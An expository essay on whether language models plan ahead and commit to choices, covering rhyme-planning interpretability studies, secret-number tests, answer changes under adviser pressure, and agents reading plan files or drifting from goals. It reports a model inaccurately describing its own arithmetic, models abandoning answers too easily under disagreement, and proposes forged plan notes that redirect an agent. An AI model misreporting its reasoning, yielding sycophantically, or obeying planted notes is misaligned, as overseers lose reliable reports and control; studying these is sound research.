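Researchers could test for commitment by waiting until the network has settled on one of two equal routes and then opening a shortcut on the other. A network that stores its best plan so far should take the shortcut whether it saves one move or ten, while a committed network should take it only if it saves ten. The researchers would have to allow for the time the network needs to extend a new route across the board, because a network that is slow to replan can look committed to its old route.

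### A rhyme chosen before the line

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans ahead, picking a rhyme before it begins the line that will contain it.

In the main example, the first line of a couplet ended with "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". The researchers broke the model's activity down into features, each of which responds to roughly one concept. Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line.

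The researchers then suppressed the features for the expected word and activated those for a replacement. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that the replacement appeared in the new line in 70 per cent of 25 poems. The same change at other tokens had no effect. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their tools missed some of the plans.

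Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, divide this kind of planning into two parts. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to the later word. Backward planning is the part that resembles a search for means. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to do both, since its "rabbit" features helped produce "like" earlier in the line, which set up a comparison with a rabbit.

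If so, this is something like filtering: once "rabbit" is in place, the model becomes less likely to produce words that would lead the line elsewhere. But a simpler explanation is association. A "rabbit" feature may just make words that often occur near "rabbit" more likely, without the model working back from the end of the line.

Hanna and Ameisen tested this explanation on an easier task, using Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). They asked the models to continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose correctly between "a" and "an", a model has to anticipate the word "accountant". The largest model produced "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it, while the two smallest always produced "a".

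When the researchers switched off the features for the coming noun, the models did worse at producing "an". When they multiplied those features by five in cases that a model had got wrong, it did much better. The effects were much weaker when they repeated the test with all the other features frozen, so that "accountant" could affect the choice of article only directly. Most of the influence had evidently passed through intermediate features for saying "a" or "an". Association between "accountant" and "an" isn't enough to explain this, so it counts as planning, though only one word ahead.

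The same models did little backward planning in couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a perfect rhyme about 60 per cent of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced its features for one rhyme with those for another, it produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. The words before the rhyme also changed, but they led up to the new rhyme no better than the original words did.

They suggest this is because a model always sees the correct earlier words during ordinary training, so it is penalized little for failing to prepare for later ones. A model trained by reinforcement has to continue from its own words, so its training may favor planning more. Planning also improved with size in these models, so the results may understate what larger ones do.

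### Looking back instead of deciding

A model could also rhyme without having chosen a word at the line break, by attending to the last word of the first line when the rhyme is due.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested this with models from three families. In the largest model of each family, probes could read the coming rhyme from activity at the line break. To find out whether the models used that information, Ma and Rui ran them on two prompts with different rhymes and copied activity from one run into the other. If the choice of rhyme is stored at the line break, copying the activity there should change the rhyme.

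The effect appeared in only one model, Gemma-3-27B, where the second line took the other prompt's rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it was close to zero. Copying activity at the last word of the first line did change the rhymes in those two models, so their rhymes still depended on that word. The 63 per cent figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, with a confidence interval from 48 to 78 per cent, but the contrast between the models is clear.

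The difference is like that between Ana, who has written the visit in her diary, and a friend who rereads the invitation whenever someone asks about Saturday. Both give the same answer, but only Ana's depends on a record of a decision. Even in Gemma-3-27B, the experiment changes a rhyme sound, and a model can choose a sound without having chosen a word.

*What's the plan?* (2026) describes similar experiments on models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, including some on answering questions. In each experiment, the researchers altered activity at a single token, such as the line break or the question mark, to test whether this changed a later rhyme or answer. For each model, they used the layer and position with the strongest effect. This is a sensible way to find out whether steering is possible, but it gives less evidence of where a model normally stores its decision.

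Jacopin makes the stronger claim that two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, commit to an answer early and irrevocably. In one test, he suppressed the natural rhyme and injected the word "around" at each token of a prompt in turn. The probability of "around" stayed at about 5 in 100 million except when he injected it at the last token, where it rose to 46 per cent. In July 2026, he added a note correcting his account to say that the position that mattered was the one immediately before the model produced the rhyme, and that changing the line break in these models had no effect.

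Jacopin uses "irrevocable" to mean that no later layer of the network reverses the answer, even when the answer is wrong. This happens while the network is computing a single word. A pocket calculator doesn't reverse its answers either, but it isn't committed to them in Bratman's sense, which involves keeping to a decision over time, when there is an opportunity to change it.

None of the rhyming experiments tests whether the model sticks with a planned rhyme when another becomes more natural. Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for both "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, so it seems to have been considering both words rather than to have chosen one. Researchers could test for commitment by letting the model write half the line towards "rabbit" and then inserting a few words that make "habit" the more natural ending. If the model still worked its way back to "rabbit", while a copy that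 started from the altered half-line chose "habit", the earlier choice would be affecting how the model finished the line.

### Whether a model has picked a secret word

A language model that offers to play hangman will say that it has thought of a word, but it may not have. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026), which argues that language agents need a private working memory, includes one model's own statement that the conversation holds no permanent record of the word and that each guess narrows the possibilities until one word emerges.

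This is only weak evidence, because models' descriptions of how they work can be wrong. When the Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one. Its internal computation had instead combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit.

A better test is to save the conversation after a model says it has picked a number from 1 to 100, run many copies from that point, and ask each copy a different question about the number. If the model has settled on a number, all the answers should fit it, so if one copy says its number is above 50 and another says below 40, the model had not settled on one.

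This test would also detect a number that the model had chosen silently. All the copies start from the same text, so their internal activity is the same up to that point, and any number fixed by that activity would be the same in every copy. The rhyming experiments suggest that a model can make such a silent choice, since a word can be active in a model before it appears in the text.

A model that fails the test might still have chosen a number and then lost it. Many models write out reasoning that the program deletes before the next turn. If the number appeared only in that reasoning, the model would have no record of it afterward. Whether the model never chose a number or lost the one it chose, it has no intention left that could filter its later options or change how it evaluates them.

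### Keeping or changing a first answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked models questions with two possible answers, such as which of two figures was the latitude of a particular city. After giving a first answer, the model received advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy, and then gave a final answer. In some conditions it could see its first answer, while in others the researchers had replaced that answer with "xx".

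Most of the results come from Gemma 3 12B, which answered 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions. It changed its first answer 32.5 per cent of the time when that answer was hidden and 13.1 per cent when it was visible. When the answer was visible and the adviser agreed or offered no opinion, the model never changed it.

The network was identical in both conditions, so the difference came from the text. The figure for hidden answers needs some care, though, because a model that can't see its first answer isn't really changing its mind. It is answering again, with some randomness. If it gives one answer with a probability of 0.8 each time, two independent attempts will differ with a probability of

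$$2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32,$$

even if nothing has happened in between. Kumaran and colleagues treat hidden answers with no advice as their baseline for this reason.

The researchers also measured confidence, using the probabilities that the model gave to each answer. This added nothing to the conversation, whereas people who are asked to rate their confidence remember the rating, which may influence what they say next. They found that seeing its own answer made a model more confident that the answer was right, and they report the same bias in GPT-4o and o1-preview.

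This is the clearest case of re-evaluation in any of these systems, and it resembles the way people rate things more highly after choosing them. But the increase was in the model's confidence that a statement was true. A first answer about a latitude is closer to a belief than to an intention, and nobody asked the models whether one course of action was better than another.

The main rival explanation is that models imitate text, and in most text people go on agreeing with what they have just said. The model's confidence may then measure only how likely it is to repeat its answer. The wording may also have mattered, since telling a model that its answer has been replaced with "xx" could suggest that the answer was faulty. One could separate these explanations by showing the model the same answer attributed to someone else.

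Models also gave up their answers too easily when the adviser disagreed. Suppose a model is 70 per cent confident in an answer, and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time picks the other one. The two pieces of evidence cancel out, and its confidence should fall to

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7} = 0.5.$$

If the adviser agrees, the model's confidence should rise to about 0.84. Some asymmetry is reasonable, because disagreement should move the model's confidence by 20 points and agreement by only 14. Even allowing for this, the models gave disagreement much more weight than agreement.

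In Bratman's terms, it is as if the override responded to the wrong thing. Showing the models their answer made them more likely to keep it when nobody objected, and an objection moved them further than its reliability justified. Training models to be agreeable could produce the second effect even if they weighed no evidence.

### When an agent reads its own plan

Many current agents write a plan to a file and read it back before each step, much as in Smallville. The same network computes the probability of each possible action $a$ from everything in front of it, including the plan $m$ as well as the situation $x$:

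$$P(a \mid x, m).$$

Altering $m$ can therefore alter what the agent does as much as altering the network would.

Suppose a language agent arranges Ana's weekends. On Wednesday, it saves the note "Saturday: visit friend, nine o'clock train". On Thursday, the program gives the model this note together with an advertisement for the concert. The model might suggest the concert 40 per cent of the time without the note, but only 2 per cent of the time with it. The note would then have the same effect as the compatibility filter in the 1988 design, although the program contains no filter.

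A drop like that could reflect either filtering or re-evaluation. The model might also treat the note as an order, in which case it would follow anyone's note just as readily. Unlike in the human studies, researchers could measure all of this without one measurement disturbing another, because they can run as many copies of the agent as they like and ask each copy only one question.

| What the note does | Does the model list the concert as an option? | How does it rate the concert? | What if the note is a stranger's suggestion? |
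|---|---|---|---|
| Filters the concert out | Rarely | As highly as without the note | The effect shrinks |
| Lowers the model's opinion of it | Often | Lower than without the note | The effect shrinks |
| Acts as an order | Sometimes | As highly as without the note | Little changes if it is still phrased as an order |

The experiment should also include copies with the note deleted and copies with a forged note about the concert. If the agent keeps arranging the visit after the note is deleted, something else is keeping it to the plan, perhaps an email it has already sent to the friend. If it follows the forged note and starts looking for concert tickets, the note is controlling its search for means. If forging the note changes nothing, the written plan isn't guiding what the agent does, and the model may have written it only because it was instructed to.

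Kumaran and colleagues' experiment is a small version of the deletion test, and it suggests that the visible record accounts for much of a model's persistence. But the experiment involved one-word answers, whereas a plan has to last through many steps and direct the search for means, as well as discourage a change of mind.

### Drifting from a goal and holding on too long

Agents that run for a long time can also drift from a goal. *Technical Report* (2025) describes a way to measure this in agents that trade shares. One group of shares serves the goal in the agent's instructions, and another serves a competing goal. The agent drifts through action if it buys from the second group, or if it saves money that it should be investing in the first.

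In some versions, the agent must pursue an intermediate goal before returning to its main one. It drifts through inaction if it fails to sell the shares it bought for the intermediate goal after that stage ends.

The two scores measure nearly opposite faults. An agent that drifts through action isn't committed enough to its goal, while one that drifts through inaction has stuck to a means after the reason for it has gone, like a traveller who keeps a hotel booking for a cancelled trip. Both scores depend only on trades, so we can't tell from them whether the agent ignored the better shares or had come to think less of them.

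Both have simpler explanations. An agent's instructions come at the start, and after a few hundred messages they are a small part of what it reads. A long list of similar purchases also makes another one more likely, whatever the goal. Failing to sell requires no action, so an agent that overlooks the change of stage will score the same as one that deliberately keeps its shares.

The agent might also hold on to the shares because of sunk costs. To test this, researchers could take shares now worth £100 and change the agent's records so that half the copies appear to have paid £120 and the other half £80, with everything else the same. If the £120 group held on more often, past spending would be influencing the agent.

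Researchers could then give the same shares to copies of the agent whose records say that a previous manager bought them. If these copies sell promptly while the original buyers keep their shares, the agent's own earlier choice matters. If both groups keep the shares equally often, the agent more likely just tends to leave things as they are.
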